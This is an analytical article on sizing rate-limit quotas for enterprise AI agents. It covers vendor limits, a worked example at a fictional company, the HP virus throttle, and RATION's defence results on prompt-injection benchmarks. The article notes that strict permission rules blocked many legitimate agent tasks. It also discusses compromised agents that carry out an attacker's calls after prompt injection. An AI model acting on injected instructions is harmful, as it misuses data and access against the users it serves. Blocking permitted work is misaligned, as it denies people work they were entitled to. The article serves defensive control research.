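Agents can exhaust a vendor's limit while doing ordinary work. *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of Zuplo, which sells gateways, collects several cases. One is a public report about GitHub's MCP server, the program that gives agents access to GitHub. A customer kept hitting GitHub's limit, and support staff traced the requests to an MCP extension in the customer's code editor. In the attached records, the hourly count rises from 2,995 to 3,050 and then to 4,192 within seconds, which means the extension used nearly a quarter of a 5,000-request allowance in that time.

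A second report concerns Sentry, a service that records software errors. Its MCP server allows each user 60 requests a minute. Three or four automated runs under one user's login were enough to "saturate the limit within seconds". With four runs, each had an average of 15 calls a minute. The runs shared one limit, as sales agents share an email bucket, but the company couldn't change its size.

nate also describes asking Claude to look through a busy code repository and getting a 403 error after about two minutes. nate blames the limit of 5,000 requests an hour, but reaching it in two minutes would take about 42 requests a second. Earlier requests may have used up part of the allowance, or the agent may have hit one of GitHub's shorter limits, which can also produce a 403 error.

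Everyone at a company shares one hourly limit on calls to Atlassian's MCP server. In 2025 Atlassian listed the limit as 500 calls on the free plan, 1,000 on the standard plan and up to 10,000 on the larger plans. On the standard plan, one agent making a call every second would use up the company's allowance in under 17 minutes. Dawson (2026), in *Atlassian MCP Server Rate Limits*, reports listing 30 tickets in one query and then being unable to make another for at least half an hour. Colleagues may have already used most of the allowance, though Dawson had done similar work the week before without trouble.

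A limit can be too tight for an agent even to start work. According to nate, an MCP server for AWS's documentation allowed about one request every 15 seconds from each network address. An agent's software has to open the connection and then ask for the list of tools. The second request got a 429 response, and the software treated the server as down. AWS fixed the problem in April 2026. In *Sanity MCP Server Error*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a similar failure when the editor sent many requests in parallel right after login. A company's own buckets need enough capacity for this initial burst.

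People write such reports when something breaks, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents run out of calls. They do show that a 429 response is poor evidence of a runaway agent. The agents in the GitHub and Sentry reports may have been wasteful, but nobody accused them of changing anything wrongly.

### Dividing 150,000 calls a day

A company can divide a shared allowance at the gateway so that one department can't use it all. Stacksync, which sells software for synchronising data with Salesforce, gives the example of an Enterprise customer with 50 Salesforce licences, which may make 150,000 calls in any 24 hours (100,000 plus 1,000 for each licence).

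Suppose this company reserves 60,000 calls for its existing programs, such as the billing system and website form. That leaves 90,000 for agents. Sales gets half of these, 45,000, and the other departments share the rest.

Dividing 45,000 by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 0.52 calls a second. The refill rate must be lower than that to leave room for the capacity, so the quota has to satisfy

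*b* + *r* × 86,400 ≤ 45,000.

A capacity of 1,800 and a refill rate of 0.5 a second use the share exactly: 1,800 + 43,200 = 45,000.

*Pricing4APIs* (Fresno-Aranda, Fernandez and colleagues, 2023), a study of how vendors describe limits and prices, uses the same 43,200 requests to show that a daily limit does little to prevent bursts. Spread evenly over a day, they come to 0.5 a second, but a daily limit also lets a caller make them all in the first second. A daily counter could also let the sales department make 90,000 calls around its reset, while the bucket's ceiling applies to any 24-hour period, the period Salesforce uses.

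In this quota, the capacity equals one hour's refill, so the share equals 25 hours' refill, or 90,000 seconds of refill. The same calculation works for any department. A department with a share of 18,000 calls would get a refill rate of 18,000 / 90,000 = 0.2 calls a second and a capacity of 720 calls.

A constant refill suits a department that works around the clock, but sales probably doesn't. In a ten-hour working day, the sales agents can make at most 1,800 + 18,000 = 19,800 calls. The other 25,200 become available overnight, when the agents have little legitimate use for them. The company could instead refill the bucket at one token a second for ten hours and one every seven seconds for the other fourteen. The daily total would still be 1,800 + 36,000 + 7,200 = 45,000, but up to 37,800 calls would be available during the working day. An agent stuck in a loop all night could make at most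 9,000 calls instead of 27,000. Nobody is likely to be watching at night, so this lower limit is a good reason to vary the rate even if the department has calls to spare.

The gateway can undercount requests to the vendor because it counts tool calls, and one tool call may cause an MCP server to send several requests. If looking up a customer takes three requests, 45,000 lookups use 135,000 of the company's 150,000 requests. The gateway should deduct three tokens for each lookup.

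The 60,000 is also an estimate, because the older programs don't go through the agents' gateway. If they use 80,000 on a busy day, the company can exceed its allowance even though every agent stays within its quota, so it should base the reserve on its busiest days. Westerman explains that Salesforce's logs can identify the app behind each call, especially if each app has its own login, and that Salesforce can send an email when usage passes a chosen percentage. This information is harder to get in some other software. In a request on Atlassian's public issue tracker, a customer asks for a display of each app's consumption, partly because the customer sees no way to plan capacity without it.

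Dividing the allowance fairly does little to limit the harm from wrong calls. The constant-rate bucket of 1,800 allows up to 3,600 calls in the first hour, as many as the looping sales agent makes with no quota. The company needs a much smaller quota, based on how many wrong changes to customer records it could tolerate. The vendor's allowance sets only the upper limit for that quota.

### Fixed shares and borrowing

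With fixed shares, one department can't use another's unused calls. If the other departments' agents make only 10,000 of their 45,000 calls on a quiet day, the sales agents still get 429 responses once they have used up their own share, even though 35,000 calls remain. Borrowing would let sales make up to 80,000 calls that day, but as with fair queuing, a runaway sales agent could also use the borrowed calls.

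By default, all the companies that use an app on Atlassian's platform share 65,000 points an hour, so a busy company can use what the others leave. In *2026 point-based rate limits*, a discussion on Atlassian's developer forum, one participant argues that this global pool is incompatible with what regulated customers expect and asks Atlassian to abandon it. Atlassian replies that it will forgive occasional hourly spikes, and it invites developers whose apps regularly exceed the limit to apply for a separate pool for each customer. Departments that borrow from one another can expect the same argument.

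One compromise is to cap how much any one caller can take from a shared allowance. In Windows 365, which provides PCs over the internet, one app could make up to 162 of the 180 requests a minute that Microsoft allowed a whole company for listing its PCs. Microsoft announced that from 30 September 2025 it would lower the cap to 90, so that a single app or user couldn't take the whole allowance. Two runaway apps could still use all 180 requests between them.

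A guaranteed minimum protects other departments even if several agents go wrong. The company could give sales 30,000 calls, divide another 30,000 among the other departments and put the last 30,000 in a common bucket, which agents use only when their own department's tokens run out. Sales can then make up to 60,000 calls, and the other departments still have their 30,000. Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, gives agents a separate limit from older programs. According to Buildkite's *Remote MCP server rate limits*, calls through its MCP server are limited to 50 a minute per user and don't reduce the organisation's ordinary allowance.

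Microsoft offers another way to share request limits in the part of Graph that handles user accounts. A program can mark each request as low, normal or high priority, and when Microsoft has to refuse some, it refuses the low-priority ones first. Microsoft recommends high priority only for requests that a user has started. A company could use priorities at its own gateway, so that it refuses requests from a nightly clean-up before those for a salesperson waiting for a customer's record. The gateway would have to assign the priority itself, just as it assigns the department.

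Borrowing is safer the sooner the borrowed calls become available again. Atlassian's example bucket for Jira holds 100 tokens and refills at ten a second, so it is full again ten seconds after a burst. Salesforce's allowance takes a day to recover. Suppose the ten looping sales agents can borrow everything that other departments aren't using, and they make 90,000 calls between 02:00 and 04:30. No other department needed those calls then, but they still count against the allowance when finance starts work at 09:00. For the rest of the day, finance would depend on Salesforce tolerating calls over the limit. Borrowing for short bursts in Jira delays other departments by a few seconds at most. With a daily allowance like Salesforce's, the company should reserve most of each department's share for that department.

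## Choosing quotas for a company with six departments

A vendor's allowance sets an upper limit on a company's quota, usually far above what its agents need. To choose the quota, the company also has to know how many calls its agents make in normal work and how many wrong calls it can tolerate. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes TechCorp, a fictional mid-sized software company with six departments: Engineering, Data and Analytics, Security, Customer Success, Finance, and Legal and Compliance. TechCorp is a convenient example because the paper already specifies what each department's agents may do.

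TechCorp can grant its agents fifteen permissions. Three let them read GitHub, propose code changes and run code. Others let them read internal documents in Confluence, read and write Jira tickets, read and post Slack messages, read email, and send email outside the company. The rest let them read Salesforce, read databases, make web requests, read files that a user uploads, and export files.

Each department has a ceiling, the set of permissions its agents can ever hold. Engineering's ceiling contains thirteen of the fifteen permissions, including reading databases. Legal's excludes database access because no legal work in the company's policy needs it. No department's agents may write to a database. A follow-up paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), implies that agents in Customer Success, Finance and Legal can't make web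 requests, and that Engineering's agents can't send external email. At least four departments have a reason to email outsiders. For example, Customer Success sends renewal proposals to customers, and Finance writes to auditors and vendors.

If an agent's ceiling allows it to send external email, a quota limits how often it can do so. Noyan sets no rates, so every rate, stop time and cost for TechCorp below is illustrative. The 600 example tasks that Noyan published don't help with setting rates, because a language model wrote them and Noyan fixed each department's share by hand, deliberately giving small departments more tasks than their headcount would justify.

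### Three constraints

The quota has to let normal work through. A bucket that starts full passes every call as long as the agents never make more than *b* + *r* × *t* calls in any period of length *t*, where *b* is the bucket's capacity and *r* is its refill rate. The company can find the busiest minute, hour and day in its logs and check *b* and *r* against each. The busiest minute mostly determines *b*, and the busiest few hours mostly determine *r*. Stripe, a payments company, gives each of its users a token bucket. Tarjan writes in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that Stripe's engineers added room for short bursts only after analysing their traffic and seeing how events like flash sales affect it.

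Deciding what counts as "busiest" takes some judgement, because the highest peak in the logs may come from an agent stuck in a loop, and a quota that allows that peak would be too high to stop the loop. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extremes by setting its thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal runs, so about one normal run in twenty exceeds them.

The department's share of the vendor's allowance is a ceiling on the same two numbers, as it was for the sales agents' Salesforce calls.

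The other ceiling comes from harm. Let *h* be the harm one wrong call does and *L* the most the company is willing to lose before somebody halts the agent. Since at most *b* + *r* × *T* calls get through by then, the quota has to satisfy

(*b* + *r* × *T*) × *h* ≤ *L*.

Solving for the refill rate gives

*r* ≤ (*L*/*h* − *b*) / *T*.

The company can tolerate *L*/*h* wrong calls. The bucket capacity *b* is subtracted from that number because an agent can use a full bucket before anyone reacts. If *b* is larger than *L*/*h*, no refill rate can keep wrong calls within the limit. Otherwise, dividing the remainder by the stop time *T* gives the highest refill rate the company can allow, so halving *T* doubles that rate.

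The right *h* depends on which failure the company is worried about. For a runaway agent, the average harm of a call is a reasonable choice. A compromised agent makes the calls its attacker wants, so *h* should be the harm of the worst call the permission allows.

### Customer Success's external email

Suppose a wrong email to a customer costs TechCorp $20, mostly in staff time for the apology, and the company is willing to lose $1,000. It can then tolerate 50 wrong emails. Customer Success sends renewal proposals in batches of up to 20, so *b* = 20. A supervisor looks through the sent emails often enough to stop a faulty agent within 30 minutes. The refill rate can be at most

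(50 − 20) / 30 = 1 email a minute.

In an hour, this quota lets through 20 + 60 = 80 emails. In the department's busiest hours, the agents need to send 90.

If there is only one such hour, the conflict is mild, with ten emails going out up to ten minutes late. But the department falls another 30 emails behind in every further hour at that pace. After four busy hours, it has sent 260 of the 360 emails it needed to send, and 100 are waiting.

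One option is a smaller capacity. With *b* = 10, the same formula allows a refill of 1⅓ a minute, and exactly 90 emails pass in the first hour. The tolerable number of wrong emails is still 50, but more of them now come from the refill, which adds 40 emails in half an hour of damage and 80 in a full hour of work. However, a batch of 20 proposals no longer passes at once, and later busy hours are still ten emails short.

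A shorter stop time works better. If the supervisor checks more often and can halt an agent within 15 minutes, the refill rate can be (50 − 20) / 15 = 2 a minute. That allows 140 emails in the busy hour, which removes the conflict. The supervisor spends more time checking, but this probably costs the company less than a queue of late proposals.

TechCorp can use a refill of 1.5 a minute, or 90 an hour, instead of 2 a minute and still keep up with the work, however long the busy period lasts. At that rate, at most 42 wrong emails go out in 15 minutes, and the supervisor can be five minutes late before the number reaches 50.

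The quotas depend on the stop time, *T*, the least certain number in the formula. Fifteen minutes is plausible on a weekday afternoon. But if an agent goes wrong at 18:00 and nobody checks until 08:00, *T* is 14 hours and the bucket allows up to 1,280 emails, more than 25 times the tolerable number. The company therefore also needs a daily cap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise recommends limits on both the rate of actions and their cumulative cost.

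If Customer Success sends 380 emails on its busiest day, a daily cap of 400 leaves a little room. It should reset at 08:00, because a midnight reset would let an agent send another 400 overnight. With the 08:00 reset, a faulty agent can send 50 emails overnight after a day with 350 legitimate ones, but 300 after a quiet day with 100. To limit this further, the company could also set the bucket's refill rate to zero at 18:00. The bucket then allows at most 20 more emails, even over a whole weekend.

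The cap also matters during the day, because *T* depends on the mistake as well as on the supervisor. A loop that repeatedly sends one customer the same email is easy to notice, but a supervisor may miss an expired discount until a customer complains, because it looks like any other offer. Over a ten-hour day, the bucket alone would allow 920 such emails, and the cap limits them to 400. That is still eight times the 50 the company wanted to tolerate, and the cap can't be set that low because a normal day requires 350 emails. For mistakes like this one, TechCorp would do better to check each offer against the current price list.

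TechCorp also has to decide whether the $1,000 applies to each department or to the whole company. If four departments each have a quota that allows 50 wrong emails, the company can send 200. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends monitoring a ceiling across all agents that share a model vendor, because one update by the vendor could change how they all behave at once. To keep the total at 50, TechCorp could divide the 50 among the departments or add a shared bucket for all external email.

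### Slack, Jira, Salesforce and file exports

The same method gives quotas for other tools. In the table, the refill rate equals the calls the agents make in a busy hour, and the capacity equals their largest normal batch. Each department listed is assumed to hold the permission. The full ceilings are in the code that Noyan released with the dataset.

| Permission | Department | *b* | *r* per hour | *T* | Most wrong calls within *T* | Tolerable |
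|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post to Slack | Engineering | 40 | 180 | 15 min | 85 | 100 |
| Post to Slack | Customer Success | 20 | 60 | 15 min | 35 | 50 |
| Write to Jira | Engineering | 30 | 120 | 30 min | 90 | 100 |
| Write to Jira | Finance | 10 | 20 | 60 min | 30 | 30 |
| Read Salesforce | Customer Success | 100 | 600 | 60 min | 700 | No reliable figure |
| Read Salesforce | Finance | 30 | 120 | 60 min | 150 | No reliable figure |
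| Export a file | Customer Success | 3 | 6 | 30 min | 6 | 10, if files are small |
| Export a file | Finance | 4 | 12 | 30 min | 10 | 10, if files are small |

Colleagues see a stray Slack message almost immediately and can delete it, so posting gets a short stop time and a high tolerance. Wrong Jira tickets take longer to notice, particularly in Finance, where fewer people read them. Finance's Jira quota leaves no margin, so if the agent runs for two hours instead of one, it can make 50 wrong changes when only 30 are tolerable. The company could lower the rate, but the agents would then fall behind in busy hours, so the company would probably prefer to have somebody check the tickets more often.

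The two Salesforce quotas together allow at most 17,410 calls in 24 hours, under a fifth of the 90,000 that the company with 50 licences had left for its agents. The vendor's allowance therefore isn't the binding constraint here, but the harm figure is missing.

### When nobody can put a number on the harm

Averaging the harm from runaway and compromised agents would be meaningless. A runaway agent that reads the same customer record 700 times does almost no harm, while a compromised agent that reads 700 different records and passes them on may do a great deal, depending on what is in them.

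People are unlikely to agree on an estimate of dollars per call, since even three levels of sensitivity proved hard to agree on in Noyan's dataset. The language model labelled each task's data as low, medium or high sensitivity, and a human expert independently labelled a sample of 60 tasks. They agreed on only 60 percent of the sample, even though the company is fictional and its policy is written down. They agreed on about 97 percent of decisions about which permissions a task needed, but most of those were easy refusals, which inflates the figure. Noyan concluded that the sensitivity labels were too subjective and left them out of the measurements.

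Noyan's permissions have risk tiers, and the follow-up weights a permission in the highest tier three times as heavily as one in the lowest. These weights are good enough to rank permissions, but they can't replace *h* because they aren't based on recorded losses.

A company can still use rough weights to decide how many tokens a call uses. If a call for an ordinary customer record uses one token and a call for a record with payment details uses 20, Customer Success's bucket of 100 covers 100 ordinary records or five with payment details. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a more formal version that gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1, based on the company's own risk documents. Before each action, the system subtracts the weight from the agent's remaining harm budget, and an agent that delegates work can't pass on a larger budget than its own. This handles unequal calls better than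 a plain count does, but someone still has to estimate the harm when writing the risk documents.

Where there is no credible *h*, a company can at best set the quota just above normal use and accept that it doesn't know how much harm the remaining calls could do. The follow-up suggests splitting the permission to read databases by the sensitivity of the data. That would help with quotas too, because reads of sensitive records are presumably rarer and could have a much smaller bucket.

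### When one call is already too many

If *h* is greater than *L*, the only quota that satisfies the formula is zero. One export can contain data on every TechCorp customer, and in that case a limit of three exports at a time gives no protection. The table's tolerance of ten files makes sense only if something else limits the size of each file.

A limit on the size of a call can lower *h*. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which proposes insurance-style budgets for agents, uses as a baseline simple limits on the number of rows an action touches, the amount of money, or the number of outside recipients. If TechCorp caps exports at 500 rows, ten wrong files expose at most 5,000 rows. TechCorp still needs the quota, because without it an agent could export the whole customer list 500 rows at a time. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* gives this reason for not relying on a ceiling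 per action alone.

If a call can't be made smaller, the company can withhold permission for it, as TechCorp does with writing to databases, or require human approval, as OWASP recommends for high-impact actions.

It could also try to keep the chance of a disaster low by capping the number of actions in each run. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) has a formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that any one action causes the disaster, and *q* the chance that it ends the run for any reason, including the disaster, success or a monitor stepping in. With an unlimited number of actions, the chance of disaster in a run is *p*/*q*. If that is more than the company's tolerance *ε*, the largest acceptable number of actions is

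*K* = ln(1 − *εq*/*p*) / ln(1 − *q*), rounded down.

An Engineering agent that runs code, with *p* = 0.1 percent and *q* = 5 percent, ends 2 percent of its runs in disaster if it has no limit. To reduce this to 1 percent, the company has to stop each run after 13 actions.

I find it hard to imagine a company being happy with that, which is no fault of the formula.

At 100 runs a day, a 1 percent chance of disaster per run means about one disaster a day. Reducing that to one a year, over 25,000 runs, would require a risk of 0.004 percent per run. A single action already carries a risk of 0.1 percent, so no cap on actions can achieve that. The company has to make each action safer, for example by running the code where it can't reach live systems. The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same from one action to the next, and the paper calls the result a bound under that assumption rather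 than a guarantee.

### Tight quotas and blocked work

The basic case for tight quotas is that any room between normal use and the quota is useful mainly to an agent that has gone wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) makes this case for containment in general, where the aim is the tightest limit that still lets the agent do its task.

A department's quota can't be very tight, because it has to cover everybody's work in the busiest hour. An agent with one renewal proposal to send needs one email, but the bucket allows 20. Noyan's follow-up measured a similar gap for permissions. Department ceilings removed 27.9 percent of the risk-weighted access that agents would have with all fifteen permissions. When a small model also predicted which permissions each task needed, the reduction rose to 84.4 percent. A total cap per task, such as three emails, would tighten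 a quota in the same way.

The drawback is that a lot of work can be blocked. With that model, 21 percent of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this share below 10 percent while granting few unnecessary permissions, and no setting met both requirements.

Noyan also tested fixed rules that forbid risky pairs of permissions, such as reading databases and making web requests. Applied to whole department ceilings, the rules cut the risk-weighted access of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent. They also blocked 6 percent of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22 percent in Security and 31 percent in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. The tasks are synthetic, and a missing permission is worse than an empty bucket, which refills. Still, a quota based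 on what a department could do, rather than on what its agents are doing, can also end up mostly restricting people who are doing nothing wrong.

Suppose the supervisor needs 30 minutes to stop a Customer Success agent that is sending wrong emails. A refill rate of 1 token a minute limits the damage to 50 wrong emails, while 1.5 a minute allows 65. The tighter quota therefore prevents 15 wrong emails, saving $300, each time an agent goes wrong. On a day with four busy hours, it also leaves 100 emails for staff to send by hand, which costs $100 at $1 of staff time each. On average cost alone, the tighter quota saves money only if an agent goes wrong more than once in every three such days, and a company should turn off agents that fail that often.

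This argument fails if the company can't absorb a loss of *L*, because then the average doesn't matter. With an *L* of $1,000, the argument is fairly convincing, and TechCorp should probably accept the 65. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that quotas need careful tuning, and lists coordinating them across agents and tools without brittle limits as an open problem.

### Trying out a quota in the logs

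A company can see which calls a quota would block before enforcing it. The gateway runs the bucket as usual but lets every call through and logs each one it would have refused. Tarjan calls this a dark launch and recommends it for every new limiter. Noyan's design has a similar mode for permissions, in which agents keep their department's full ceiling and the system records each use of a tool that it would otherwise have denied.

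The log should contain the time of every call, including those that would have passed. The algorithm needs only these times and the number of tokens each call requires, so the company can replay a month of calls through twenty quotas in an afternoon and count the refusals under each.

Those counts don't show how agents would react to a refusal, because the trial lets every call through. If Customer Success's agents send 100 emails at once, the log records 80 would-be refusals. With the quota in force, agents that wait and try again would send all 80 within 54 minutes, and the delay might not bother anyone. Agents that give up would leave 80 customers without an email. The number of refusals is the same in both cases, so the company should also calculate how long each call would have had to wait.

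Somebody then has to review the refusals and decide which were right. Noyan did this with the department ceilings. In the first set of example tasks, 46 conflicted with a ceiling, and most of these were reasonable work that the ceilings should have allowed. Finance needed Jira, for instance, and three departments needed to read email. In other cases the ceiling was right, and Legal had to send its data requests through Data and Analytics instead of querying the database. After Noyan revised the ceilings and the policy and regenerated the tasks, three conflicts remained. A quota based on job descriptions is likely to have similar gaps.

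The trial has to include the periods when the quota would matter most. To make the example tasks realistic, Noyan had the language model include end-of-quarter rushes, production incidents and sudden requests from executives. A four-week trial could easily miss all three. Finance's quota in particular shouldn't take effect until the trial has covered the end of a quarter.

A quota on trial doesn't block any calls, so TechCorp should keep a generous limit in force meanwhile, perhaps 1,000 external emails a day. Once the real quota is enforced, Tarjan recommends alerts that show how often it refuses calls, and a switch to turn it off if it refuses them by mistake. That switch suits Stripe, whose main concern is keeping its service available, but for agents it would remove the protection just when something unusual is happening. A second, larger quota that a named person can switch on for an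 hour would help Finance handle the end of a quarter without removing the limit altogether.

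## Two experiments that set limits from normal behaviour

A quota set just above normal use can catch a faulty or compromised agent only if the agent's behaviour differs from normal in something the gateway counts. Researchers have built and tested limits based on normal behaviour at least twice. In the early 2000s, Hewlett-Packard's research lab in Bristol limited how quickly a computer could contact machines it hadn't recently used. In 2026, researchers at Perplexity, an AI search company, and at Purdue and Rutgers universities built RATION, which compares an agent's calls with those from earlier runs of similar tasks.

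### The virus throttle

The Bristol project was a response to worms, programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) cites an estimate that one worm, SQLSlammer, infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes. Antivirus software of the time recognised a worm by a fragment of its code, so somebody had to find the worm and write a matching rule before the software could stop it.

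*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposes a limit that works without anyone having to recognise a worm. An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, whereas a healthy one contacts new machines at a lower rate and often returns to those it has used recently. The throttle therefore slows only connections to new machines.

In the version that Twycross and Williamson tested, the throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and treats each outgoing connection as follows:

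1. A connection to a machine on the list goes through at once.
2. If the list has a free place, a connection to a new machine also goes through, and that machine joins the list.
3. Otherwise the connection waits in a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same machine. That machine replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest entry, which frees one place.
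5. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks every further attempt.

Once the list has filled for the first time, this is equivalent to limiting connections to new machines with a token bucket that holds one token and refills at one token a second. A computer that sits idle all night doesn't build up a larger burst, because the fourth step never frees a second place. Connections to machines on the list use no tokens.

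For agents, refusing a call is usually safer than delaying it, but Twycross and Williamson chose delay because a false alarm then makes a legitimate user wait briefly instead of losing the connection. The fifth step removes most of the danger of delay, since a worm's connections stop permanently when the queue fills.

In normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful of connections, so a queue of 100 almost certainly meant that a program was misbehaving. The throttle could then cut the machine off without waiting for a person to notice. For agents, the one-a-second limit sets the refill rate *r*, and the queue limit sets the stop time *T*.

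If a worm tries *s* new machines a second, the queue grows by *s* − 1 connections a second and fills after about 100/(*s* − 1) seconds. Until then, the worm reaches roughly one machine a second.

There was little data on normal use. Earlier observations had suggested that a computer often contacts no more than one new machine a second. The researchers who ran the throttle on their own computers reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic from part of Hewlett-Packard's internal network and replayed it through a simulated throttle. A company can test a trial quota in much the same way, by replaying its agents' calls. Most of the traffic passed without delay, and the throttle flagged none of it as a worm. Twycross and Williamson called these results preliminary, gave no figures for the delays, and were still running a larger trial.

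### Fast worms and slow ones

Twycross and Williamson measured stopping times using two real worms and a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. The last column gives the predicted time, calculated from the formula.

| Worm | New connections tried per second | Time until blocked | Connections that got out | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 | 5.3 s |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 | 2.6 s |
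| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 | 1.0 s |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 | 0.8 s |
| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 | 0.1 s |

The formula fits up to about 100 connections a second. Above that, the throttle stopped the worms sooner than a steady stream of connections would explain, perhaps because the worms sent them in bursts. The paper gives Nimda's speed as about 200 connections a second in one place and 120 in another. With the throttle, a worm that could have tried thousands of machines in a minute reached at most one.

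The slowest worm in the test still tried 20 machines a second. By the same formula, a worm trying two a second would run for 100 seconds and reach about 100 machines, and one trying 1.1 a second would run for nearly 17 minutes and reach about 1,000. At one a second the queue never grows, so the worm can contact 86,400 machines a day. Twycross and Williamson claimed only to stop high-speed worms and recommended using the throttle alongside ordinary antivirus software.

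The limit still helps against a worm that has to slow down to escape it. At one new machine a second, Nimda would have scanned at less than a hundredth of its normal speed, which gives people time to respond. But going slowly doesn't hurt an attacker who uses an agent to copy one valuable file.

A company could use the same alarm in its own gateway. Suppose the gateway halts any agent after refusing 100 of its calls. With the example email quota, the looping sales agent would be halted after about two minutes, having sent 24 wrong emails. The quota alone would allow 140 in the first hour. The threshold must be higher than the number of refusals a legitimate batch would cause, and an agent that sends one wrong email a minute would never reach it.

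The gateway could also count only emails to new addresses. In a later paper, Williamson applied the throttle to email, because a virus sends messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses. An agent emailing an expired discount would write to a different customer each time, so this limit would catch it. The limit would miss an agent that emails one customer over and over, just as the original throttle does not slow a program that floods one of the five machines on its list, so the ordinary bucket would still be needed for that case.

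### When only some machines have a throttle

A throttle stops an infected machine from infecting others, so the benefit depends on how many machines have one. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a closed network of 16 vulnerable computers and repeated each experiment ten times. Without throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes to infect them all. With throttles on a quarter or half of the machines, it took slightly less time. With throttles on three quarters, it infected about half the machines in about 20 minutes and still hadn't reached all 16 after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, the worm couldn't spread.

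Throttling a quarter of the machines cut the worm's network traffic by about a quarter, and throttling half cut it by more than half, but the infection time didn't rise. This may be because a few unthrottled machines can scan all the others within minutes on such a small network.

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2004) found that limits on individual computers slow a worm in proportion to the number of computers that have them. Limits at backbone routers, which carry many computers' traffic, were much more effective, slowing the worm about as much as a limit on every computer behind those routers would have.

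A gateway for agents is like a backbone router, and an agent that logs in to the email system directly is like a computer without a throttle. Suppose eight of ten sales agents go through the gateway and share the email bucket, and the other two log in directly. If all ten start sending one wrong email a second, the eight can send at most 140 in the first hour, while the other two send 7,200. A company that covers 80 percent of its agents therefore prevents less than 80 percent of the damage, and nearly all of the rest comes from the agents that bypass the gateway.

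The choice of what to count also matters. Wong, Bielski and Studer (2005) compared several ways of limiting worms, using normal and attack traffic from a large network. Limits based on DNS, the system that looks up a machine's numerical address from its name, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. A program normally looks up a name before it connects, but a worm that picks numerical addresses at random doesn't. The equivalent for a sales agent might be an email to an address that appears in no customer record. Normal work would produce few of these, so the company could give them their own very small bucket without slowing follow-ups to customers.

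### How RATION limits a task

RATION combines a few limits from the user's request with others from past runs. Before a task starts, a language model assigns the request to a category, such as scheduling or payments, and picks out any limits the user stated. An ordinary program then checks each call the agent proposes, so text hidden in an email or web page can't make the checker allow a call.

RATION has four kinds of control. The first restricts a single call according to the request, for example by allowing email only to the address the user named. The second enforces a total that the user stated, such as three emails for the whole task. The third allows only the tools that appeared in past runs of the same category. If a call violates any of these three, RATION blocks it and reports to the agent which rule it broke.

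The fourth control is the one that resembles a quota. It sets thresholds for the number of tool calls in a task, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs in the category. With 40 past runs, that is the 38th-lowest value. With fewer than 20, it is the highest.

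Exceeding a threshold has a milder result than breaking one of the other rules. RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the call is necessary. If the call is necessary, the agent can propose it again. RATION multiplies the threshold by 1.5 after each prompt, so that a long but legitimate task doesn't stop at every step.

So the threshold doesn't cap the agent's total calls. If it starts at 10 tool calls, the agent gets a prompt at the 11th call and the threshold rises to 15. The next prompts come at the 16th, 23rd and 34th calls. An agent that proposes every held call again gets 12 prompts on its way to 1,000 calls, assuming it breaks no other rule, whereas a total cap of 10 would have stopped it at the 11th.

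### Results with the full system

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four prompt-injection benchmarks. DTap, the largest, covers 14 areas of work, and an automated attacker wrote its attacks. AgentDyn has open-ended shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes. The other two, AgentDojo and ASB, are older. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap and the older GPT-4.1 for the rest.

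In the table, the first number in each cell is without any defence and the second is with RATION.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite an attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
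| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are good results, particularly because RATION achieved them without stopping the agents from working. One of the 13 other defences in the comparison, which gives the agent only a fixed set of tools for each task, cut successful attacks on DTap to 11.2 percent, but agents using it completed only 27.3 percent of their tasks under attack.

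The drop from 53.7 to 1.4 percent on AgentDyn was measured with GPT-4.1, which Du and colleagues used because a comparison of defences needs attacks that sometimes work. Without any defence, none of the AgentDyn attacks and only 0.2 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. A company using a newer model shouldn't expect RATION to prevent half of all attacks of that kind, since the model already resists them.

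DTap is a better guide, because its attacks still work on GPT-5.4 and several of its areas correspond to company departments. RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40.6 to 4.0 percent in customer service, from 54.5 to 16.7 percent in customer-record systems, and from 32.8 to 10.3 percent in finance. In legal work, it cut the share only from 56.7 to 34.7 percent.

### What the thresholds added

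The main results don't show whether limits based on past behaviour caused them, so Du and colleagues added the four controls one at a time, on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks.

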